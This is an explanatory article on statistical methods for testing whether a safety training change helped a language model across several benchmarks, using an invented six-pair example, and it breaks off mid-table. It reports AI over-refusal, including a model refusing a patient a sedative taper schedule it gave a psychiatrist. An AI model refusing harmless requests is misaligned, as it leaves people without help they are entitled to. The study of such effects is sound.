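# Combining several benchmark results to test whether a safety training change helped

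## Comparing a model before and after a safety training change

Safety training aims to make a language model behave safely, for instance by declining a request for help with a weapon even when the user disguises it. Developers often revise this training by adding examples, switching methods or changing the reward the model receives for good answers. To find out whether a revision helped, they run the new model on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Some scores go up and others may go down, and developers usually summarize them with an average.

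An average score can rise while one of its components falls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes figures for two earlier models on the consumer site claude.ai. Claude Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 99.20% of harmful requests and refused 1.54% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 98.54% and refused 0.47%. Averaging the percentage of harmful requests answered harmlessly with the percentage of harmless requests not refused gives 98.83 for Sonnet 5 and 99.04 for Opus 5. Opus 5 has the higher average by about 0.2 points, even though it scored 0.66 points lower on harmful requests. These are two different models, so the comparison is not evidence about any particular training change, but an average could hide a decline in the same way when comparing one model before and after training.

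### Over-refusal and the direction of a score

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a well-documented side effect of safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes fine-tuning three small open models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The rate of successful defence rose above 90% on two of the models and above 75% on the third, but the refusal rate for prompts that only looked toxic exceeded 20%. According to the paper, training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse every prompt that it processes in a similar way. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes over-refusal partly to wording. Answers in safety data sets tend to open with the same stock refusal, and the model comes to associate that opening with surface features of harmful prompts, some of which also appear in harmless questions such as how to kill a frozen computer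 process.

A benchmark made up only of harmful prompts cannot register this loss, since a model that refused everything would get full marks on it. Even a fairly large loss can leave the safety score almost where it was. In an experiment in *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason about written safety rules, removing the general rules from the rule set lowered one model's jailbreak safety score from 93.56 to 92.92. The over-refusal rate meanwhile went from 11.64% to 15.87%. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training.)

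Over-refusal is better when lower and the jailbreak score is better when higher, so averaging the two raw numbers would be meaningless. Converting each result to an oriented score, where higher is always better, fixes this. For a percentage that is better when lower, this usually means subtracting it from 100. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging several models into one, does this in an appendix because both of its safety benchmarks contain only harmful prompts and so don't measure over-refusal. Its balanced safety score is (R_h + 100 − R_b)/2, where R_h is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and R_b is the percentage of harmless prompts refused. A model scores 50 whether it refuses every prompt or none.

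Orienting the scores so that higher is better on every benchmark doesn't remove trade-offs between benchmarks. On one model family, Llama, the *SLIM* method ranked first of eleven on an average over five domains, but third when safety was left out of the average, because it had traded multilingual quality for safety.

*Best Practice* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and notes that others call it a "benchmark". This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI.

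### The six-pair example

A small invented data set, the six-pair example, illustrates the statistics. A developer trains twelve models in six pairs. The two runs in a pair share a seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and use the training data in the same order. The developer randomly chooses one of the two to get the safety training change. The other, the baseline, gets the same training and the same amount of computing without the change. The developer then scores all twelve models on three benchmarks, orients the scores, and subtracts the baseline's score from the changed model's score in each pair. The table gives these paired differences in percentage points.

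| Pair | A: refusing harmful requests | B: resisting jailbreaks | C: answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| 3 | +6 | +1 | +4 |
| 4 | +2 | +5 | +3 |
| 5 | −1 | +4 | +6 |
| 6 | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| Mean | +3.2 | +2.8 | +2.8 |

The unit of replication is the training run, not the benchmark question, because the aim is to find out whether the change would help again in a new run.

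Runs are paired by seed to remove noise. Some seeds give better models than others, whatever the developer has changed, and subtracting one paired score from the other cancels the effect the two runs share. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the formula Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y), where X is the changed model's score and Y is the baseline's. The benefit of pairing therefore depends on the covariance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that, compared with unrelated runs, pairing makes the difference less noisy if the two scores are positively correlated, equally noisy if they are uncorrelated, and noisier if they are negatively correlated. A shared seed helps most when it controls the main sources of randomness in training.

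On a single graphics card, a fixed seed can control all the sources of randomness in training. When Du trained the same configuration twice with one seed, the two accuracies matched exactly. Large runs spread over many processors are rarely so repeatable, and the two runs in a pair may also use different hardware or run at different times. The example therefore assigns the change by coin toss, so that none of these differences can systematically favour it.

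### Flipping the signs

On benchmark A, the changed model did better in five of six pairs. This could have happened by chance even if the null hypothesis were true, meaning that the change had no effect on the refusal of harmful requests. The one-sided p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to the change as the one observed. It is one-sided because only gains count as favourable. The developer chooses a significance level beforehand, conventionally 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*), so this rule limits false alarms to that rate. A larger p-value does not justify any conclusion, including the conclusion that the change was useless.

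The sign-flip test computes such a p-value by counting. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed it in 1935 and tried it on Charles Darwin's measurements of fifteen pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The notebook *resampling tutorial 2b* reproduces his argument that if the two kinds of seed were alike, each pair's difference in height would have occurred "with equal frequency with a positive or with a negative sign".

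Suppose the change has no effect on benchmark A scores. Then each run in a pair would have scored the same with or without the change, and the coin toss decided only which score to subtract from the other. The opposite toss would have turned pair 1's difference of +5 into −5. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes, and each gives one pattern of signs on the differences, whose sizes are 5, 4, 6, 2, 1 and 3.

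The observed differences add up to 19. The largest possible sum is 21, when all six signs are positive. The second largest is 19, when only the 1 is negative, which is the observed pattern. Every other pattern gives 17 or less. So 2 of the 64 patterns give a sum of at least 19, and p = 2/64 = 0.031.

The developer may reject the null hypothesis for A at the 0.05 level if they predicted from the start that scores would rise. A developer who would have been equally interested in a fall must also count the patterns at the other extreme, which gives a p-value of 4/64 = 0.063.

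The test requires the two runs in each pair to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping their labels does not change the probabilities. It does not require the differences to follow a bell curve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses the test on training seeds, gives the alternative condition that the paired differences be independent and symmetric about zero, and notes that equal means are not enough. In the six-pair example, the coin toss guarantees exchangeability. A developer who skipped the toss would have to defend symmetry as an assumption, and six differences are too few to check it.

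### Ranks in place of sizes

The Wilcoxon signed rank statistic is a variation on the same idea. To calculate it, we rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs and starting from 1 for the smallest, then add up the ranks of the positive differences. On A, the sizes are the whole numbers from 1 to 6, so the ranks equal the sizes. The positive ranks add up to 20 and the negative ranks to 1.

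The p-value is again the fraction of the 64 sign patterns that are at least as favourable as the data, which here means that their negative ranks sum to 1 or less. Two patterns qualify, one with no minus sign and one with a minus on rank 1 only, so p = 2/64 once more. B and C each have one negative difference, at rank 2. Three patterns have negative ranks that sum to 2 or less: no minus, a minus on rank 1 only, or a minus on rank 2 only. For both benchmarks, p = 3/64 = 0.047.

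The sign-flip test on the sum and the signed rank test agree here only because the numbers are tidy. Suppose pair 5 had lost 30 points on A instead of 1. The differences would then sum to −10, and 33 of the 64 sign patterns give a sum at least that high, so the p-value is 0.52. The signed rank test counts the loss of 30 only as the largest of the six differences, so the negative ranks sum to 6. Of the 64 patterns, 14 give a negative-rank sum of 6 or less, so the p-value is 0.22. The sign test is cruder still. It counts only how many differences are positive, so its p-value is 7/64 = 0.11 whether the loss is 1 or 30.

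Course notes from the University of Minnesota rank the three common procedures by robustness. A single extreme value can ruin the result of a procedure based on the t test, because it uses the actual sizes of the differences. Signed rank procedures withstand up to about 29% of such values, and sign procedures up to half. Whether robustness is desirable depends on what caused the extreme value. A 30-point drop on refusals might come from a crashed job, or it might be a real effect that the developer most needs to know about.

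Benchmark scores are often fractions of a few hundred questions, so two differences may have the same size, or a difference may be exactly zero. Analysts commonly drop the zeros and give tied differences the average of the ranks they would have occupied. Standard tables of the statistic are then slightly wrong, but recounting the sign patterns with the averaged ranks corrects this. In the Minnesota notes' worked example, which has twelve pairs, the recount changes the p-value from 0.039 to 0.033.

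### How small a p-value six pairs allow

With n pairs there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so a one-sided p-value cannot be smaller than 1/2ⁿ. The minimum for a two-sided test is twice that, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves for the general case. This minimum affects the test's power, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the change helps by a given amount.

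Du's experiments show that a two-sided sign-flip test with three seeds cannot detect a gain of any size at the 0.05 level. Du modified image and text classifiers in ways expected to raise accuracy by roughly one or two points, and trained each version under the same three seeds. The average gains ran from 0.64 to 1.82 points, and the two-sided sign-flip p-values from 0.24 to 0.50. An ordinary unpaired t test on the text data gave 0.03 and 0.003. Three pairs have only eight sign patterns, so the exact two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/8 = 0.25 (Du's 0.24 comes from drawing the signs at random instead of listing them all). Du presents the nonsignificant results as a deliberate guardrail against overclaiming, but even a gain of thirty points would have been nonsignificant. Du expects moderate effects to become detectable from five seeds, but the minimum two-sided p-value with five is 2/32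 = 0.063. A two-sided test needs at least six seeds, and a one-sided test at least five.

Adding questions to each benchmark would not lower this floor. It would reduce the noise in each score, which is why the International Network's guidance lists the number of test items among the factors that affect power.

### Three benchmarks, three chances to be wrong

Each benchmark in the six-pair example has a p-value below 0.05. But the developer ran three tests, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If the change did nothing and the tests were independent, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

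The best-known fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and counts a result as an improvement only if its p-value is at or below that threshold. Hemerik's proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so m tests at level 0.05/m have a combined false-alarm risk of at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05. This holds however the benchmarks are related, which is an advantage when the same models produce all the scores. But when the p-values tend to rise and fall together, the true risk is well below 0.05, so the correction is stricter than it needs to be and reduces the power to detect a real improvement.

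For three benchmarks the threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The p-values for A (0.031) and for B and C (both 0.047) are above it. With six pairs, a signed rank test can pass only if all six show gains, which gives a p-value of 1/64 = 0.0156. A fourth benchmark would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and then no signed rank result could pass. A paired t test would give A a p-value of 0.013, below the threshold for three benchmarks, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which can't be verified from only six differences.

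Fifteen of the eighteen differences in the table are positive and all three benchmarks moved in the predicted direction, but the developer cannot claim an improvement on any of them. The correction does not take into account the agreement among the benchmarks. Whether it allows any claim depends only on the smallest p-value, here A's 0.031, so the result would have been the same if B and C had gone down. Counting the positive signs would not solve this. The probability of fifteen or more heads in eighteen independent coin tosses is 0.004, but these eighteen differences come from only six pairs of runs, and three scores from one model may well rise and fall together. To use the agreement as evidence, the developer needs a single test that combines the three benchmarks and treats each pair of runs as one coin toss.

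## What "better overall" can mean

A single test needs a single null hypothesis, and "better overall" is too vague to define one. It could mean that an average rose, that at least one result improved, that every result improved, or something in between. The same change can meet one definition and fail another.

Each meaning of "better overall" is a claim about true effects, which one experiment can only estimate. Let δₖ be the true effect of the safety training change on benchmark k, meaning the average paired difference the developer would find with an unlimited number of pairs of runs. The scores are oriented so that a positive δₖ is an improvement. K is the number of benchmarks, which is 3 in the six-pair example. The observed means in that example, +3.2, +2.8 and +2.8, estimate the three true effects. The null hypothesis for each claim below is that the claim is false.

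### Five claims and their null hypotheses

Developers most often claim that the weighted average rose. They give each benchmark a nonnegative weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The claim is Σ wₖδₖ > 0, and the null hypothesis is Σ wₖδₖ ≤ 0. The weights determine how large a gain on one benchmark must be to offset a loss on another. If the true effects δₖ on A, B and C are +4, +4 and −5, the equally weighted average rises by 1 point. With half the weight on C and a quarter on each of the others, it falls by half a point.

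A weaker claim is that at least one benchmark improved. Its null hypothesis is the global null, δₖ ≤ 0 for every k. An average can rise only if at least one of its components does, so a rise in the average implies this claim, but the reverse doesn't hold. With effects of +1, +1 and −5, two benchmarks improve while the equally weighted average falls by 1 point.

*Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Tamhane and Dmitrienko, 2010) describes how medical statisticians handle the same problem with endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures. The "at least one" definition suits trials in which improvement on any single endpoint would be enough to show that a drug works. For trials that look for an overall effect, statisticians usually start from a narrower null hypothesis, that the drug has no effect on any endpoint (δₖ = 0 for every k), and test it against the alternative that no effect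 is negative and at least one is positive. A change that helps on A and harms on C fits neither hypothesis. Rejecting the narrower null is therefore evidence of an effect somewhere, but it is still an assumption that nothing got worse.

The most demanding claim is that every benchmark improved. Its null hypothesis is that δₖ ≤ 0 for at least one k. A change with effects of +4, 0 and 0 improves at least one benchmark but doesn't meet this standard. Tamhane and Dmitrienko mention trials for migraine, Alzheimer's disease and osteoarthritis that require success on several endpoints at once.

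A developer may instead accept small losses and claim that at least one benchmark rose and none fell by more than its non-inferiority margin εₖ, the largest loss declared tolerable in advance. The null hypothesis is that δₖ ≤ −εₖ for some k, or δₖ ≤ 0 for every k. If each margin is 1 point, effects of +4, −0.5 and −0.5 on three benchmarks satisfy this claim. If each margin is zero, the claim is that every benchmark improved.

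Spotify uses a rule of this kind for its A/B tests, which show a new version of a product to randomly chosen users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the example of a new feature meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes serve as a guardrail, so that music doesn't gain at the expense of podcasts.

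Finally, the developer can claim that at least u of the K benchmarks improved, for some number u chosen beforehand. The null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the δₖ are positive, which statisticians call a partial conjunction hypothesis. The claim is "at least one improved" when u is 1 and "every one improved" when u is K. Values in between put no limit on losses on the other benchmarks. For example, effects of +4, +4 and −5 satisfy "at least two of three" even though the loss on C is five times the margin.

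The table applies all five claims to some invented true effects, with equal weights, margins of 1 point and u = 2.

| True effects on A, B, C | Average rose | At least one improved | Every one improved | None fell beyond its margin and one rose | At least two improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| +4, −0.5, −0.5 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| +4, +4, −5 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
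| +1, +1, −5 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| +0.6, −0.9, −0.9 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| +9, −3, −3 | yes | yes | no | no | no |

"Every one improved" implies all the other claims, and each of them implies "at least one improved". The claims about the average, the margins and the count are logically independent. The claim with margins can hold even when the average falls, as the fifth row shows.

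To choose among these meanings is to decide what would justify adopting the change, and that decision determines which statistical correction is right. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that every correction for multiple testing implies a decision rule. The Bonferroni correction fits the rule "adopt the change if any benchmark improves". Few developers would want that rule for safety training, since it ignores any benchmarks that get worse.

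### Counting the benchmarks that improved

Counting the benchmarks with a p-value below 0.05 is an unreliable way to find out how many improved. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show that this practice, common in their field, produces more false alarms as the number of data sets grows. Researchers who compare two equally good algorithms on 100 independent data sets should expect to count five wins.

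Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published a valid test for "at least u of K" in 2008. As Wang and Owen (2015) explain in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, the test sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest to test whether they could all come from benchmarks with no improvement. Under the null hypothesis, at most u − 1 benchmarks really improved. In the worst case, these have the smallest p-values, so the evidence for one more improvement has to come from the others.

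The simplest version applies the Bonferroni correction to the remaining p-values. The p-value for "at least u of K" is then the u-th smallest of the original p-values multiplied by K − u + 1. The signed rank p-values in the six-pair example are 2/64 for A and 3/64 for both B and C, which gives:

- at least one improved: 3 × 2/64 = 0.094
- at least two improved: 2 × 3/64 = 0.094
- all three improved: 1 × 3/64 = 0.047

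To get a lower bound on the number of improved benchmarks, the developer starts with u = 1 and raises u for as long as the tests succeed. Dror and colleagues note that this bound may exceed the number of data sets a researcher can identify as improved. In the six-pair example, the first test fails, so the bound is zero.

Yet the p-value for the strongest claim, that all three benchmarks improved, is below 0.05. A developer who had committed in advance to testing only that claim could make it, even though the Bonferroni correction allowed no claim about any single benchmark. This looks paradoxical, because if all three improved then at least one did. But the Bonferroni test for "at least one" uses only the smallest p-value and corrects for having had three chances to find a small one. The test for "all three" needs no correction, because it requires every benchmark to pass. A better test for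 "at least one" would also use the other two p-values.

Dror and colleagues also describe a version that uses Fisher's method of combining p-values. It is often more powerful, but it assumes that the data sets are independent, which is hard to defend when the same twelve models produce every score.

### Choosing a direction before seeing the results

All five claims require the developer to decide, before seeing the results, whether a higher or lower score is better on each benchmark. If the change has no effect and the benchmarks are independent, each average difference is about as likely to be positive as negative, so all three will be positive about one time in eight. A developer who chooses the directions afterwards can make all three positive every time. Even on a single benchmark, a developer who would count a change in either direction as a gain has to double the one-sided p-value,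 which brings C's to 0.094.

A test of improvement must judge whether each benchmark score got better or worse by what the developer values, not by which way they expect the score to move. For example, a developer may well expect a safety training change to increase over-refusal. If it does, the result is still a loss, even though the developer predicted it.

### Refusal strictness and improvement

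This difference matters in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which ran 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed 5,067 questions. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three cover over-refusal (OR-Bench-Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and harm in a health context (Health-ORSC). A response scored 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal on the harmful requests, an answer on OR-Bench-Hard and a true statement on TruthfulQA.

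Item response theory, a set of methods from educational and psychological testing, estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the version the study uses, a model with ability θ passes a question with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates models above that level from models below it. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards.

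Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations among many scores. This step used the 134 models with a valid score on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third benchmark of harmful requests lie at one end of refusal strictness, with OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, and is almost uncorrelated with strictness. Contextual harm combines Health-ORSC with AdvBench and has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. The number of factors is less certain than the 77%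 suggests, since some statistical criteria favoured two. The researchers consider only the existence of at least two factors robust, and they caution that the names summarise patterns in the data and may not correspond to validated traits.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, and their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

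The researchers next asked how well a short test could reproduce an average of several benchmarks. They chose 25 questions for each model based on its earlier answers, then used the answers to predict how the models would rank on the full average. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 randomly chosen questions, a larger gain than any of their methods for choosing better questions achieved.

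The correlations between benchmarks explain the effect. For the three refusal benchmarks, the mean correlation is (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3 = −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the two negative correlations positive and raises the mean to +0.78. In the original average, OR-Bench-Hard cancels much of what the other two have in common. After the reversal, all three scores depend on the same trait in the same direction, and a few questions are enough to place a model on it.

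But that trait is refusal strictness, because the reversed OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on the reversed average, while one that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one scores 67. On the original average, the scores are swapped. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the average easier to estimate, but the average then measures something nobody should want to maximise. A developer testing for improvement should leave OR-Bench-Hard as it was and accept that it correlates negatively with the other benchmarks.

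An equal-weight average can still be unfair when every score is oriented correctly. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only one rewards answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would earn about 62 points out of 100 from those five alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately, and advise evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and justify any weights.

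The negative correlations also suggest that a change that only makes a model stricter would raise scores on A and B and lower scores on C. In the six-pair example, all three means rose, which extra strictness alone would not explain. But the correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't prove that every training change has to lower one kind of score to raise the other.

### Borderline requests

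Most people agree on the better response to clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. Suppose the developer adds a benchmark of borderline requests, such as questions about a pathogen that either a vaccine researcher or an attacker might ask, and the changed model's refusal rate on them is 10 percentage points higher. Whether this is an improvement depends on the developer's policy for borderline requests, which varies among developers.

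Developers have also moved in opposite directions over time in how often their models refuse. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reported the share of its unsafe requests that models fulfilled. The share rose from 12% to 35% between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but fell from 33% to 7% between Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o fulfilled 30%, more than earlier GPT-4 models, which was consistent with OpenAI's recently published, more tolerant policy. Scoring every extra refusal as progress would penalize OpenAI for following that policy.

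More careful labelling can settle some of these cases. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three reasons why annotators disagree about what is safe: they make mistakes, the written policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. Better instructions can reduce the first two, but they can't resolve a disagreement over values, such as whether an informative answer about sexual behaviour is acceptable.

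There may also be no single better direction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that for many of a model's tendencies both too much and too little are harmful. One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly. To describe such cases they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

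P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory, θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of an ideal band, and A scales the peak to 1. The chance of success is highest in the middle of the band and about one half at either limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary model, in which a higher θ is always better.

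Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, but not refusal. If refusal of borderline requests also has an ideal band, the same 10-point increase in refusal rate would help a model that started below the band and harm one that started near the top. Always counting a higher rate as better, or always counting it as worse, would then be incorrect. The developer could instead write down the correct response to each request in advance and score agreement with that list.

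Another option is to restrict the directional test to requests where the right response is clear. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, keeps 15 prompts with no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose separate from its main set of 141. A well-aligned model from any developer should refuse these 15 at least 95% of the time. If a developer can't say what the right response to the remaining requests is, it would be better to report them separately than to guess which direction is an improvement and add them to a combined test.

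### An advance prediction tested on five models

In medicine, a refusal that looks safe can be dangerous. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored models on 60 clinical scenarios for harm by commission (saying something dangerous) and harm by omission (leaving out what the person needs). In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor who will prescribe more for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to taper the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked about the same case.

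A benchmark that counts only commission would treat the refusals as harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 itself, applying a protocol by the physician Gringras, gave each of them a 2 for omission on a scale from 0 to 4. That score is open to dispute, because two physicians using a different rubric gave a later Opus refusal of the same request a 0, and no clinical guideline validates the ten-day schedule in the reference answer. The set also includes six control scenarios in which caution is correct, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

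Before collecting the main data, Gringras registered a prediction that the more safety training a model had received, the more it would withhold from patients compared with doctors. Gringras also registered a ranking of six models by safety training, based on public information. GPT-5.2 returned many blank responses, so Gringras excluded it under the registered rules. For the other five, the correlation between the predicted and observed rankings was 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475. Claude Opus 4.6, ranked highest for safety training, had the largest gap in withholding between patients and doctors, but Llama 4 Maverick, ranked lowest, had the second largest.

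This result is almost uninformative. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and only five of those have a correlation of 0.90 or more with the predicted order: the exact match and the four orders that swap one pair of neighbours. Their share is 5/120 = 0.042. Including orders with the next possible correlation, 0.80, raises the share to 8/120 = 0.067. The prediction could therefore succeed only if the observed order matched it exactly or differed by one swap of neighbours. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was close to zero, and that test was inconclusive too. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so the relationship could be strong in either direction.

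The simpler prediction, that models withhold more from patients, did better. Gringras tested it on 22 matched pairs of scenarios, averaged over the same five models, and found a p-value of 0.003. Both results relied on pilot data that the registration had excluded and on scores from Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored its own answers. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also found an overall gap, but put it at 0.06 instead of 0.65 for Opus and at 0.83 instead of 0.38 for Llama 4. More scenarios would have made the estimate of each model's gap more precise, but a useful test of the link with safety training needed more models, because only that would have increased the number of possible orderings of the models.

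## Coherence and the coherent signed rank statistic

In the six-pair example, the developer predicted gains on all three benchmarks and got them, but the Bonferroni correction does not count this agreement as evidence. Researchers who study cause and effect without experiments have long treated such agreement as evidence in itself. They call results coherent when every outcome moves in the direction predicted beforehand. The coherent signed rank statistic applies this idea in a single test.

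### The argument from coherence

The argument goes back to a remark by Fisher about observational studies, in which the researcher does not assign the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups may differ in other ways too. Around 1945, the statistician William Cochran asked Fisher how such studies could get from association to causation. Fisher replied, as Cox (2004) retells it, "Make your theories elaborate". This puzzled Cochran at first, because the usual advice is to keep theories as simple as the facts allow. Rosenbaum (2010), in *Design of Observational Studies*, quotes Cochran's 1965 explanation that Fisher meant researchers should think of as many different consequences of a causal hypothesis as possible, then plan studies to check whether each one holds. The hypothesis can stay simple, provided it makes many predictions that could fail.

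The predictions have to be made before looking at the data. Rosenbaum sees no value in an elaborate theory built afterwards to fit unexpected patterns. For the same reason, Small (2024), writing on protocols for observational studies, lists the handling of multiple outcomes among the things to settle when planning the analysis.

Rosenbaum reasons that if an incoherent result would have been a serious obstacle to a causal claim, then the absence of incoherence should strengthen the claim. He illustrates this with a study of class size in Israel by the economists Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy. Israeli schools generally split a year group once it has more than 40 pupils, so a slightly larger year group often has much smaller classes. In one pair of similar schools, 46 fifth-graders formed two classes of 23, while 40 fifth-graders formed a single class. If the schools with smaller classes had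 done much better in mathematics but much worse on the verbal test, an investigator could hardly have claimed that small classes improve achievement. In fact, the schools with smaller classes tended to do better on both tests.

If an incoherent result would lower the probability that the claim is true, a coherent result must raise it. This is because the probability before anyone sees the results is a weighted average of the probability after a coherent result and the probability after an incoherent one. How much a coherent result raises the probability depends on how often such a result would occur if the claim were false.

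Suppose a developer thinks a safety training change has a 50% chance of working, and that a change that works would raise all three benchmark scores 90% of the time. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall after a useless change, independently of the others, all three would rise one time in eight, and seeing three gains would increase the probability that the change works to 88%. But if something else tends to push the scores up together, so that all three would rise 80% of the time even after a useless change, the probability increases only to 53%.

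### When one unwanted cause produces the whole pattern

The second calculation contains the main objection to the argument, which is that a single unwanted cause can produce a coherent pattern as easily as the treatment can. In the Israeli study, the schools with slightly larger year groups might also have had more educated parents, whose children might do better on both tests. The two scores would then depend on the same background and would not be independent evidence of the treatment's effect. Rosenbaum accepts that an omitted characteristic of this kind remains logically possible.

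In the six-pair example, the coin toss answers part of the objection by preventing existing differences between the runs from systematically favouring the change. But it can't show which feature of the change raised the scores. If the new training examples were better written than the old ones, the model might have become better at following all kinds of instructions, raising all three scores without any specific gain in safety. A developer who compares existing models instead of assigning the change at random faces both problems.

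Researchers can answer the objection by predicting a pattern that the unwanted cause would not produce. The psychologist Donald Campbell, quoted in Rosenbaum's (2004) *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, wanted researchers to measure each theoretical quantity in at least two ways, with the irrelevant influences on each measurement as independent as possible. By this standard, benchmarks A and B are a weak pair, since extra strictness alone would raise both. It would lower C, so strictness alone should not make all three rise as predicted. C therefore adds far more to the argument than another benchmark of harmful requests would.

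C would not rule out a general gain in following instructions, since that might also help the model answer harmless requests. To rule it out, the developer could also predict that some score will stay the same. Rosenbaum describes such a prediction in a study of a California law that, from 1991, banned handgun purchases by people convicted of violent misdemeanours. Garen Wintemute and colleagues compared people with such convictions who applied to buy a handgun in the two years before the ban with people whose applications the state denied in 1991. Those denied a handgun later committed fewer gun and violent crimes, but the two groups differed little in other crimes. A general fall in lawlessness would probably have reduced both kinds. The developer might similarly predict no change on a benchmark of instructions unrelated to safety, such as putting a list in alphabetical order.

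An outcome that the treatment doesn't affect is useful for detecting hidden bias only if the suspected cause of that bias does affect it. As Rosenbaum points out, random numbers are unaffected by any treatment, but they can't reveal a hidden bias. If the cause is only weakly related to the outcome, even a large bias may produce only a small difference in it. With only six pairs, a nonsignificant difference on the extra benchmark would be weak evidence that the score had stayed the same.

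Even a well-chosen prediction relies on an argument about what a real improvement would look like. Rosenbaum acknowledges that if this argument is open to dispute, so is the claim of coherence. Most people would accept that a safer model should refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. But if the developer added borderline requests and predicted more refusals, a critic who thought the model should answer those requests would call the predicted increase incoherent with a real improvement.

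### Adding up the signed ranks

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill used the word "coherence" in 1965 without defining it precisely. In 1997, Rosenbaum proposed a statistic that measures it. R Documentation's *Sensitivity Analysis for a Coherent Signed Rank Statistic With Multiplicity Correction*, which covers Rosenbaum's software for the method, describes the statistic as the sum of the signed rank statistics for several outcomes. Each outcome must be oriented so that a large value is in the expected direction, and the test is one-sided.

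To calculate it, the developer ranks the paired differences on each benchmark separately, as in the ordinary signed rank test, and gives each rank the sign of its difference. The statistic is the sum of these signed ranks over all pairs and benchmarks. If dᵢₖ is the paired difference for pair i on benchmark k, and rᵢₖ is the rank of its size among all the differences on that benchmark, then

T = Σᵢ Σₖ sign(dᵢₖ) · rᵢₖ

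Each pair's score is the sum of its signed ranks, and T is the sum of the pair scores. The table shows the signed ranks for the six-pair example. They equal the original differences because the sizes of the differences on every benchmark are the whole numbers from 1 to 6.

| Pair | A | B | C | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +3 | +1 | 9 |
| 2 | +4 | +6 | −2 | 8 |
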